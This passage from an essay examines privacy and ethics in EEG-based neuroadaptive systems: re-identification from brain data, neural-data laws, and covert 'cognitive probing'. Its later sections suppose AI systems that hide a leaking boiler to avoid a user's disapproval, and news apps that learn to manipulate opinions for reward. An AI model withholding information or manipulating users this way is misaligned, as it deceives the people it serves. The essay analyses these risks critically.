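These error rates are too high to find one person in a large population. At an error rate of 6.7 per cent, comparing the host's recording with those of 10,000 strangers would produce about 670 false matches. But if her employer knows that an anonymous recording comes from one of 20 staff and has another recording of each, the comparison would produce only about one false match. The employer could then use other clues, such as working hours, to identify her.

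In *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested identification more directly, in groups of eight to 292 people. Classifiers trained on one session from each person and tested on the other sessions identified the right person about 70 per cent of the time on average across seven datasets. One dataset contained reactions to good and bad feedback, the kind of response the robot would collect. In *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng and colleagues also inferred people's gender and whether they had used a brain-computer interface before.

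A device could send a short summary of the signal instead of the signal itself. Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026), in *NeuroPriv*, tested whether this protects people. They reduced each stretch of EEG from 36 people to 17 numbers, such as the strength of particular brain rhythms. The numbers were supposed to show only whether someone was resting or doing mental arithmetic, but they revealed the person's gender more accurately than that. The researchers then trained a neural network to transform the numbers so that they kept the information about arithmetic and lost the rest:

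| Inferred from the data | 17 numbers | After the transformation | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting or doing arithmetic | 79% | 78% | 50% |
| Gender | 86% | 56% | 50% |
| Age group | 79% | 47% | 33% |
| Identity | 69% | 21% | 3% |

The transformation helped a lot, but an attacker could still identify people seven times as often as by guessing. These results depend on how the researchers divided the data for training and testing. With a different division, an attacker could learn nothing about age from the original 17 numbers, but could still use them to identify people about 72 per cent of the time.

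The embeddings that newer systems such as NeuroSkill store can leak information too. In *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a simple classifier used embeddings from a model built for another task to identify which of 15 people a recording came from. It was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for guessing.

In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) recovered the strength of different brain rhythms from the embeddings of three large EEG models, even for people whose data had not been used to train the attack. This kind of information identified people in the NeuroPriv experiment, though the strengths are not secrets in themselves. Adding noise to the embeddings made them harder to link to known people but did not hide the rhythms. None of the defences Tai tested hid the rhythms while keeping the embeddings useful. Tai does not claim that an attacker could reconstruct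 the original recording or identify someone without another sample from them.

### When the record is wrong

A false entry can harm the host as much as a true one, and may be harder for her to deal with. She can ask her bank for proof of a payment she never made, but if the robot wrongly records that she didn't mind her friend's tax evasion, she can only deny it. Someone who trusts the headset more than they trust her will discount her denial, because a person with something to hide would deny it too.

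Several people might have a reason to use such a file:

- An employer might take Wednesday's entry as a sign of dishonesty and refuse her a job in accounting.
- A life insurer might interpret strong reactions to wine as a drinking problem and charge her more.
- In a custody dispute, her former husband's lawyer might point out that she didn't react when a father in a film slapped his child.
- A government might look for sympathisers of a banned movement. Frank and colleagues imagine a repressive regime using their method to find people who recognise leading members of the underground opposition. But someone could recognise a face from a wanted poster.

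The accuracy a decoder needs depends on who is using it. In the attack by Martinovic and colleagues, the first guess at the card was wrong for about 80 per cent of participants. The attack may still help a thief, who can try several answers and loses little if the first is wrong. In a criminal investigation, the same method would point to the wrong answer for most people.

Missing reactions can be as misleading as false ones. Suppose the host hears ten racist jokes in a year and finds all of them disgusting, but the decoder detects her disapproval only 70 per cent of the time. On average, the file will show no objection to three of the jokes, and a hostile reader could quote only those.

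To challenge an entry, she would need to know how often the decoder makes mistakes in similar situations, which version produced the entry and what other explanations the robot considered. She might also want an independent expert to analyse the original recording, which would be impossible if the robot had deleted it to protect her privacy. One compromise would be to keep the original recordings on her own device for a few weeks, encrypted so that only she can release them.

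Even if a second decoder agreed with the first, that wouldn't show what she thought of her friend's remark, because both might be responding to surprise. A safer protection is a rule barring employers, insurers and courts from using such records to judge people, however accurate the records are.

### Processing on the device

Zander says in *A cartoon vision became research*, an article from BTU, the Brandenburg university where he teaches, that he would not send his own brain signals to an unknown company. His team's principle is to process the signals on the user's device and transmit only interpreted states, such as "surprise" or "joy". Zander Labs designed the system it announced in January 2026 to work this way.

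Keeping the raw recording on the headset protects the wearer. Neither the company nor a thief who breaks into its servers can then search the recording for signs of illness, compare it with recordings from other services or analyse it again with a later decoder.

But the decoded states may be exactly what the host wants to keep private. Zander gives the example of a user who says "I'm feeding my cat" while her brain signals show joy. Few people would mind a company knowing that, but "joy" stored next to an election result would reveal a political opinion. In an interview in *Made in Europe* (Pinnow, 2025), Zander proposes training AI with "I like" and "I don't like" signals. The person's judgements would then be the training data, so the AI could not learn from them if the device withheld them.

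These judgements could identify the host even if her name were removed. If 33 yes-or-no judgements were independent and each divided people into equal halves, there would be 2³³ possible patterns, or about 8.6 billion, enough to give everyone on Earth a different one. Real opinions overlap, so it would take more judgements to identify her, and with a decoder that is right 70 per cent of the time it would take at least about 280. The robot could collect that many reactions in a few weeks. An attacker would also need another source of her opinions to compare them with, such as her social media posts.

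A stricter design would keep the decoded states and the user model on the device as well. The robot needs only a command to speak now or wait, so the device could send "wait" without a reason. Someone who observed many of these commands could still infer some of her preferences, but much less easily than from a list of reactions. However, this design would prevent the company from using her reactions to improve its AI for other customers.

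*Federated learning* tries to avoid this drawback. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, which the company combines with changes from other devices. According to Gomasta and colleagues, methods like this protect recordings during training but don't stop anyone from inferring private information from the data that a finished system is designed to send out.

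### Inspecting, correcting and deleting the record

The host can challenge an entry only if she can see it. SCJN's *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), a case summary from Mexico's Supreme Court, shows how a company can make this difficult. A Chilean user of Emotiv's Insight headset opened an account in the company's cloud and recorded his brain activity. He could not export his own recordings because he had the free licence, not the paid one.

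Even with full access, she couldn't understand every kind of data. She could understand "disapproval, 70 per cent" or the weight the robot gives to interruptions, but not a page of voltages or an embedding. A useful inspection tool would therefore show her the robot's conclusions in words, the entries behind each one, and everyone who has received them.

If she disagrees with an entry, the robot could delete it, replace it or add her objection. Adding the objection keeps a record of how often the decoder is wrong, but it also leaves the original entry in the file. If she says that the judgement recorded on Saturday had nothing to do with abortion, she may not want the file to suggest that it ever did. The choice should be hers, because protecting her from a record that could be used against her is more important than improving the robot's training data.

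A time limit on storage reduces what anyone can infer from the record. In the earlier example, five approving reactions gave a 53 per cent probability that she supports the party, and ten gave 83 per cent. A robot that deletes each entry after a month might never hold ten reactions at once.

This works only if the robot also removes the old entries' effect on the user model. In the simple calculation, it can do this by dividing the odds by 1.35 for each approving reaction it deletes. If it deletes the ten entries but keeps the odds, the file will still give an 83 per cent probability that she supports the party, and she will no longer be able to see why.

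In a neural network, each training example slightly changes a large number of weights, and later examples change the same weights, so simple arithmetic can't remove one example's effect. The most reliable solution is to retrain the network without the deleted data, which can take a lot of computation. Researchers are developing faster methods, known as *machine unlearning*, but it is hard to prove that these methods have removed all of an example's influence.

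How much this matters depends on what the trained model reveals. If the host's reactions are among millions used to train a general decoder, the decoder may contain little specific to her. Tai tested whether an attacker could tell which examples a classifier had been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored between 0.5 and 0.7. When Xia and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no reported privacy attacks on the models in brain-computer interfaces. A personal user model differs from a general decoder because its purpose is to predict one person's reactions.

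Regulators can require companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data protection authorities, took the view that an authority may order a company to erase a model it had developed with unlawfully processed data.

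### Chile's ruling against Emotiv

Guido Girardi, a former senator, was the user who couldn't export his recordings. He sued Emotiv. According to the Supreme Court of Chile's (2023) summary, he complained that the Insight headset did not adequately protect the privacy of its users' brain data, and argued that this violated several constitutional rights, including those to privacy and freedom of conscience.

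Emotiv replied that users sign consent forms and that it anonymises the data before any research, according to BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023). Its system sent recordings to the cloud automatically, and users who didn't want to share them for research had to opt out.

A lower court rejected the complaint, but on 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in Girardi's favour. The news site Context reports that the decision was unanimous and that the court ordered Emotiv to erase the data it had collected on him. It calls the ruling the first of its kind. The court did not ban Emotiv from Chile, but it told the responsible authorities to make sure that the sale of the headset and the handling of its data followed the law. *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) discusses this instruction.

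The decision relied on a 2021 constitutional amendment, which Girardi himself had proposed. The amendment protects brain activity and the information derived from it. A decoded judgement seems to fit this wording, since the robot derives "disapproval" from the host's EEG. The user model is a harder case, because the robot also derives it from microphones, cameras, her answers and a language model's general knowledge.

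The court did not have to decide such a case because Girardi's complaint was about recordings. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* argues that the law remains unclear about commercial software that draws conclusions from neural activity. The article also takes seriously the criticism that ordinary privacy law could have produced a similar result. If so, a country whose general privacy law covers inferences may not need special rights for the brain.

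### Recordings, judgements and user models in other laws

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes this general approach. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whichever sensor produced it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such information includes opinions and assessments about someone. The host's user model is therefore personal data even where it is wrong, and she can ask the company for a copy, for corrections and, in many circumstances, for deletion.

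The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation. In 2022 the same court ruled that this protection can also cover data that reveal such characteristics indirectly, as when publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, the week of entries could be sensitive data even though no entry names a party or a religion. A moral judgement that reveals none of the listed characteristics, such as her view of people who keep extra change, might receive only ordinary protection.

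The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by political opinion, religion or sexual orientation. The Act defines biometric data to include measurements of physiological characteristics, which probably covers EEG. But it's unclear whether moral disapproval counts as an emotion, or whether the second ban applies when one program decodes only "approval" and another later infers a political opinion from the stored approvals.

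In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and other states have since passed laws of their own. Colorado's definition covers information generated by measuring the nervous system, but only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. If a robot can already identify its owner and records her EEG only to learn her manners, the recordings may fall outside this definition. Inferences about her religion, health or sexual orientation can still count as sensitive data in Colorado, but political opinions are not on the state's list.

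California's definition has no such identification condition. It excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, which suggests that it covers a judgement decoded from EEG. A user model that mixes EEG with camera footage is again harder to classify. However, California's general privacy law treats inferences about a consumer's preferences and attitudes as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile, so the host could ask to see and correct the user model even if it doesn't count as neural data.

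In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It covers neural data and other data that allow conclusions about mental states, including decoded judgements and user models. But it isn't binding, so the host could not use it to make a company delete anything unless her country turned it into law.

| Law | Raw recordings | Decoded judgements | User model |
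|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, with extra protection for some | Yes, with extra protection for some |
| Colorado | As neural data only if used to identify people | Extra protection for some topics | Extra protection for some topics |
| California | Yes | Probably as neural data | Yes, as personal information |
| UNESCO recommendation | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding |

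The guests have weaker protection in practice than the host. Her file contains their remarks, and her reactions to them may suggest things about their characters. The GDPR generally doesn't apply to a private person's purely household activities, so the guests might have no claim against her if everything stays on a device she controls. They would have rights against a company that uses the data for its own purposes, but to use them they would first have to find out that the robot was listening.

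## Could the system test or influence the person it learns from?

So far the robot has mostly waited for things to happen and recorded the host's reactions. It could learn faster by making things happen, as when it varied the volume of its announcements to find out whether she minded the noise or the interruption. But her experience of a test may change the attitude the robot is trying to learn.

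### Cognitive probing

The conference abstract *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics* (Krol and Zander, 2019) defines a *cognitive probe* as a single action that a computer starts, or takes advantage of, to learn from the user's brain response. The action can be a sound, a message or a change on the screen. A notification that would have appeared anyway becomes a probe if the system uses it to learn whether notifications increase the user's workload.

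In cognitive probing, the system repeatedly presents an event, decodes the person's reaction, updates its user model and uses the updated model to choose the next event. The last step separates probing from simply recording reactions. In machine learning, a program that chooses its own training examples in this way is doing *active learning*.

Simple forms of probing already exist. Krol and Zander's example is an experiment by Kohlmorgen and colleagues (2007), in which a computer played sounds to people while they worked and estimated their mental workload from their brain responses. The implicit cursor experiment is another, since every jump tested what the participant thought of that direction. The attacks that flashed pictures of bank cards to headset users also fit the definition. These probes revealed how busy people were, where they wanted a cursor to go or what they recognised, but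 not their moral or political attitudes.

### A news app that chooses its headlines

Suppose the host reads the news in an app that has access to her headset. Many cities charge drivers to enter the centre, and the app's owner wants to know the highest daily charge she would accept. Her limit could be any whole number of euros from 0 to 15, and the app initially considers all 16 equally likely. She disapproves of every charge above her limit. If the decoder never makes a mistake, the app can find her limit with four headlines about different cities, all of them true:

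| Daily charge in the headline | Decoded reaction | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| €8 | No disapproval | €8 to €15 |
| €12 | Disapproval | €8 to €11 |
| €10 | No disapproval | €10 or €11 |
| €11 | Disapproval | €10 |

Each headline halves the number of possibilities. An app that relied on whatever stories appeared in the news would need many more. Suppose each story mentions a random charge from €1 to €15. To be sure that her limit is €10, the app has to see her reactions to both €10 and €11. On average, it takes 7.5 stories for one of these charges to appear and another 15 for the other, for a total of 22.5 stories instead of four.

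Choosing which stories to show helps because a reaction is most informative when the app can't predict it. If the app assigns equal probability to approval and disapproval, a correctly decoded reaction gives it one bit of information. If it assigns 95 per cent probability to one of them, the reaction gives only 0.29 bits on average. So the app should keep choosing the stories for which it is least able to predict her reaction.

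With a realistic decoder that is right 70 per cent of the time, the app would need at least 34 headlines on average, because choosing one of 16 equally likely limits takes four bits and each reaction supplies at most about 0.12 bits. The host would probably notice 34 stories about driving charges in a week, but perhaps not if the app spread them over a year. For now the example is hypothetical, because Gherman and Zander's decoder couldn't tell whether readers agreed with a comment.

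Even an accurate app would be a strange source of news, because it would choose stories for what they reveal about the reader. It could leave out a flood in the reader's town, since almost everyone would react badly to the flood and the app might learn nothing from one more such reaction.

### Agreeing to a test without knowing the question

The host knows she is wearing a headset, and she may have agreed to let the app use it to personalise her news. In an ordinary survey about driving charges, she would also see each question and could skip it, ask who wanted to know or give a false answer. She can't do any of this with the headline about a €12 charge, because she doesn't know that the app is using it as a question.

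Krol and Zander point out that a system can hide its probes and that people may be unable to suppress their responses. They therefore call for strict ethical guidelines, full disclosure and informed consent, and want users to own their data. The programme of NAT26 (2026) describes Krol as a co-founder of Zander Labs, so he and Zander have a commercial interest in the technology they want to limit.

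But full disclosure is hard to combine with probing. If the app labelled a headline "We are testing your opinion of driving charges", the host might react to the label instead of the headline. She could instead agree in advance to certain topics and purposes, for example by letting the robot test her opinion of its manners but not her politics. Afterwards, she could read a list of the probes and what the system concluded from each, and delete any she objected to. Psychologists use a similar procedure, called *debriefing*, when they have to hide an experiment's purpose. But an experiment usually ends after an hour or so, while a household robot could run thousands of probes over several years, and hardly anyone would read a list that long.

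The law has so far focused on consent to data collection. Colorado, for example, requires companies to get specific consent for neural data and to renew it every 24 months if they have had no contact with the person, according to IAPP's *Mind matters*. The host could give this consent, knowing exactly which data the app collects and why, without learning that the app had chosen a headline to test her.

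Refusing may also give the app information about her opinions, for example if she takes the headset off whenever the news turns to abortion. A design that respects refusal would have to let her block a whole topic in advance and not record the block as evidence of her opinion.

At work, people may not be free to refuse, because managers often decide which equipment their staff use. Krol and Zander argue that employees must control all access to what a system learns from probes, both single responses and the models built from them. They also want regulation against unauthorised access before any employer uses the technology. These measures would protect an employee from a manager who wanted to see her data, but the system could still test her, and to refuse that she would need a right to do the job without the headset.

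Probing can also make it unclear who is responsible for an action. Suppose the robot mentions each of the host's friends in turn, decodes her reactions and leaves one friend off the guest list for her birthday. She never decided to exclude him, and may not know why she reacted to his name. But the robot's manufacturer could argue that the decision came from her brain. If the robot had shown her the list before sending the invitations, the decision would clearly have been hers.

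### Machines with an agenda

In *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Stephen Fairclough calls systems that both monitor and affect their users "machines with an agenda". The agenda is the goal that designers have given the system, such as keeping a user's frustration low, and the actions it can take to reach that goal. Fairclough argues that users have to give up some control over the interaction in return for software that learns and adapts to them. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends largely on how well the system turns users' goals and values into suitable actions.

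A system can serve a person badly even if it decodes every reaction correctly. Suppose a robot's goal is to keep its host's disapproval as low as possible, and it discovers that her boiler is leaking. She will disapprove when she hears about it. The robot could avoid this by getting the boiler repaired or by not mentioning the leak, and keeping quiet is easier. The host wants a dry house, but her brain recordings will look equally good either way until water comes through the ceiling.

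The two goals can also conflict because someone else benefits. If the news app earns money from advertisements, its owner may want her to read for as long as possible, while she wants to find out what happened and go to bed. A decoder that detected her interest fading would help the app keep her up reading.

Fairclough makes an argument about how such systems are built, but doesn't measure how often their goals diverge from their users' goals. In related research published in 2015, Fairclough and colleagues found that as people repeatedly used a system that assessed their psychological state, their own assessments moved closer to the system's. They may have learned to notice something real, or they may have trusted the machine over themselves. If they trusted the machine over themselves, a robot that told the host "You disapproved of that" could persuade her that she had.

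### A book that changes with its reader

Krol and Zander introduce *affective probing*, which tests emotional reactions, with the example of a neuroadaptive book that Zander and colleagues imagined in 2016. The book records the reader's brain responses to events in the story and learns, for example, which character is her favourite. It then rewrites later passages to manipulate her experience. Krol and Zander call the example speculative, but such a book could create a feedback loop in which the user model selects what the reader sees, what she sees changes her reactions, and those reactions train the model.

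A little arithmetic shows what this loop can do to a mistake. Suppose the reader's liking for a character is a number between 0 and 1. She likes the detective slightly more (0.52) than the detective's brother (0.50), but the decoder gets this wrong and reports that she prefers the brother. The book makes him the hero of the next chapter. Suppose also that each chapter about a character closes a tenth of the gap between her liking for him and 1. After one chapter, her liking for the brother is

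0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.55

After five chapters about him, her liking for him is about 0.70, while her liking for the detective is still 0.52. She prefers him, so the estimate, which was wrong at first, is now correct.

A test of the user model at this point would find it accurate, and the reader would confirm that the brother is her favourite. But the test can't show whether the book detected a preference she already had or created it. Researchers could find out by choosing the hero at random for other readers. If those readers also came to prefer whichever character they were given, the book would be creating the preference.

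The example assumes that seeing more of a character makes the reader like him more. She might get bored with him instead, and the loop would then correct itself. Nobody has built the book, so there are no results to show which would happen.

### What is known about changing preferences

There is much better evidence that people's preferences change as they act and interact with others. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review this research in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that measuring a preference is itself an intervention, and that AI developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets. After people choose between two options, they often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Brain scans show that difficult choices can also leave lasting changes in how the brain represents value. How a researcher asks a question matters too. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky,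 people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read how many patients would survive than when they read how many would die, although the outcome was the same.

This is partly an argument for brain data, because recording the host's spontaneous reactions avoids prompting her with questions. But she still experiences the probes, and the news app's headlines might make driving charges seem more important to her than before.

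Probing may also influence the host most when the app learns most from it. According to Kanwal and Tran, choices change preferences most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. The news app learns most from charges close to the host's limit, where her opinion is likely to be weakest. A headline about a €50 charge would hardly change her mind, but the app would also learn nothing new from her reaction. The research concerned choices, not headlines or brain decoders, so it is only a reason to look for the effect here.

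Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A decoder that analyses brain activity in the first second after an event will probably detect mostly the first layer. Suppose the host wants to become someone who reads long books, but short videos make her happier from minute to minute. A system that adapts to her reactions will show her more videos. If she eventually loses interest in books, the system will have changed her identity by satisfying her short-term wants, even though it has no representation of her identity.

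Some influence is acceptable. Parents, teachers and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, and the host might ask the robot to help her become more patient. Kanwal and Tran therefore want AI developers to control how their systems influence people so that, among other things, people's values change only in ways they endorse on reflection and not through manipulation.

Endorsement is an imperfect test because influence can produce it too. After a year of one-sided news, the host may believe she has finally seen the truth and be glad of the change. Her earlier opinion can't be the final authority either, because people also change their minds for good reasons. A partial solution is to tell her how her opinion changed, including which stories the app withheld, and ask whether she still endorses the change, so that her answer is at least informed.

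### Accurate predictions and favourable reactions

Whether a system gains by changing people depends on what earns it reward. Suppose the host approves of 60 out of every 100 stories in the news app, and the app can't predict her reactions any better than by always guessing the more common one. The app could leave her opinions alone, or it could choose stories that gradually changed them:

| What happens to her opinions | Correct predictions | Favourable reactions |
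|---|---|---|
| They stay mixed | 60 | 60 |
| She comes to approve of 90 stories in 100 | 90 | 90 |
| She comes to disapprove of 90 stories in 100 | 90 | 10 |

An app that earns reward for favourable reactions gains 30 points if it makes her easier to please. If some sequences of stories happen to make her more approving, reinforcement learning will make the app choose them more often, even if it doesn't understand persuasion or intend to manipulate her. Donoso's proposed brain reward also depends on favourable reactions, because it favours answers that raise activity in the brain's valuation regions. The cursor also learned from favourable reactions, but it could hardly have changed what participants wanted, because the researchers had shown them the target.

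Rewarding accurate predictions is safer if the app has no say in what she reads. An app that just predicts her reactions to a newspaper can improve its score only by modeling her more accurately. However, the table shows that an app that also chooses the stories can gain by making her more predictable, and that it gains as much from a reader who hates everything as from one who loves everything. To remove this incentive, developers could let a separate program choose the stories and never reward that program for the accuracy of later predictions.

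### When the user model is out of date

People also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that priorities shift with age, and that hunger or stress can alter what people want within hours. An old user model can then reflect preferences the person no longer has. Suppose the host has overcome her distrust of a regional accent. If the news app still relies on her reactions from three years ago, it may keep showing her crime stories from that region because they used to hold her attention.

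A system can discard old data, but it then has less evidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that the decoder makes no mistakes and that the host disapproved of 80 per cent of the robot's first 200 interruptions. Her children then leave home, the house becomes too quiet, and she now disapproves of only 20 per cent. A model that averages everything would need 200 further interruptions before its estimate fell to 50 per cent. A model that uses only the last 20 would need about ten, and one that uses only the last five would change its prediction after about three.

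But the model with the shortest memory would also detect changes that hadn't happened. If the host still minded 80 per cent of interruptions, she would object to fewer than half of the last five about 6 per cent of the time. With a decoder that is right only 70 per cent of the time, the model would wrongly classify her as usually not minding about 28 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for the model that uses the last 20. A robot with a worse decoder therefore needs to keep more old data, which makes it slower to detect that she has changed.

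How long the robot should remember a preference also depends on what kind it is. It should forget by the next morning that she was too tired for music. But if she enjoys one film about a swindler, it shouldn't discard years of evidence that she cares about honesty. The robot would have to work out whether a brain response reflected a mood or a value before deciding how long to keep it.

Forgetting old data is sometimes not enough, because a robot that has stopped interrupting her gets no new reactions to interruptions. To find out whether she still minds, it has to interrupt occasionally or ask her whether anything has changed now that the children have gone. Limited probing can therefore protect her from decisions based on outdated data.

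### What could limit testing and influence?

Defenders of probing can reply that people test and influence one another all the time. A good host watches her guests' faces and changes the subject when someone looks uncomfortable. Editors test different headlines to see which attracts more readers. Krol and Zander add that people sometimes want a machine to manipulate their emotions, as when they choose to watch a horror film.

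These comparisons show that influence isn't wrong in itself. But a guest can see that his host is watching and can keep a straight face, and everyone in the cinema sees the same film. A neuroadaptive system could use reactions a person can't hide to choose a different test for each person, without telling anyone. The remedies have to deal with this combination.

The robot could make its tests visible by showing a small light during each one or explaining it afterwards. It could also tell the host what it had concluded and let her decide what to do about it, for example by asking, "I think you'd like me to wait. Is that right?" This lets her correct it. But if people's views of themselves move towards a machine's assessment, as Fairclough and colleagues observed, a robot that constantly displays its conclusions may influence her more than one that doesn't. It would be safer for the robot to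 ask her opinion before showing its own estimate.

*A right to refuse.* The host could exclude topics from testing, or turn off probing while the robot kept learning from events it hadn't arranged. The right would mean little if the robot then stopped working properly, or if her employer could require her to waive it.

*Separating learning from persuasion.* A company could promise never to use what it learned about her attitudes to change them. It couldn't stop the user model from affecting the system's behavior entirely, because the model would then be useless, but it could limit the purposes for which the system uses it. For example, the robot could use her opinion of interruptions to decide when to speak, while the program that chose her news had no access to her political reactions. An outside auditor could check which programs had access to that data much more easily than whether a particular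 headline was meant to persuade her.

*Limits on what the system may optimise.* Developers could train the robot to do its tasks well and use her reactions only to rule out certain ways of doing them. The robot would then get no reward for making her more approving, but it could still withhold information about the boiler unless the developers also required it to report problems.

Krol and Zander want an additional safeguard for systems that affect emotions, because a feedback loop could push someone into an extreme state. Suppose the neuroadaptive book responds to fear with a more frightening scene, and each round makes the reader's fear 20 per cent stronger. After ten rounds, her fear would be about six times as strong (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). A fixed limit on how frightening the book may become would stop this even if the decoder misjudged her fear. Krol and Zander also call for an open debate about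 whether computers should manipulate employees' emotions at all, even with every safeguard in place.
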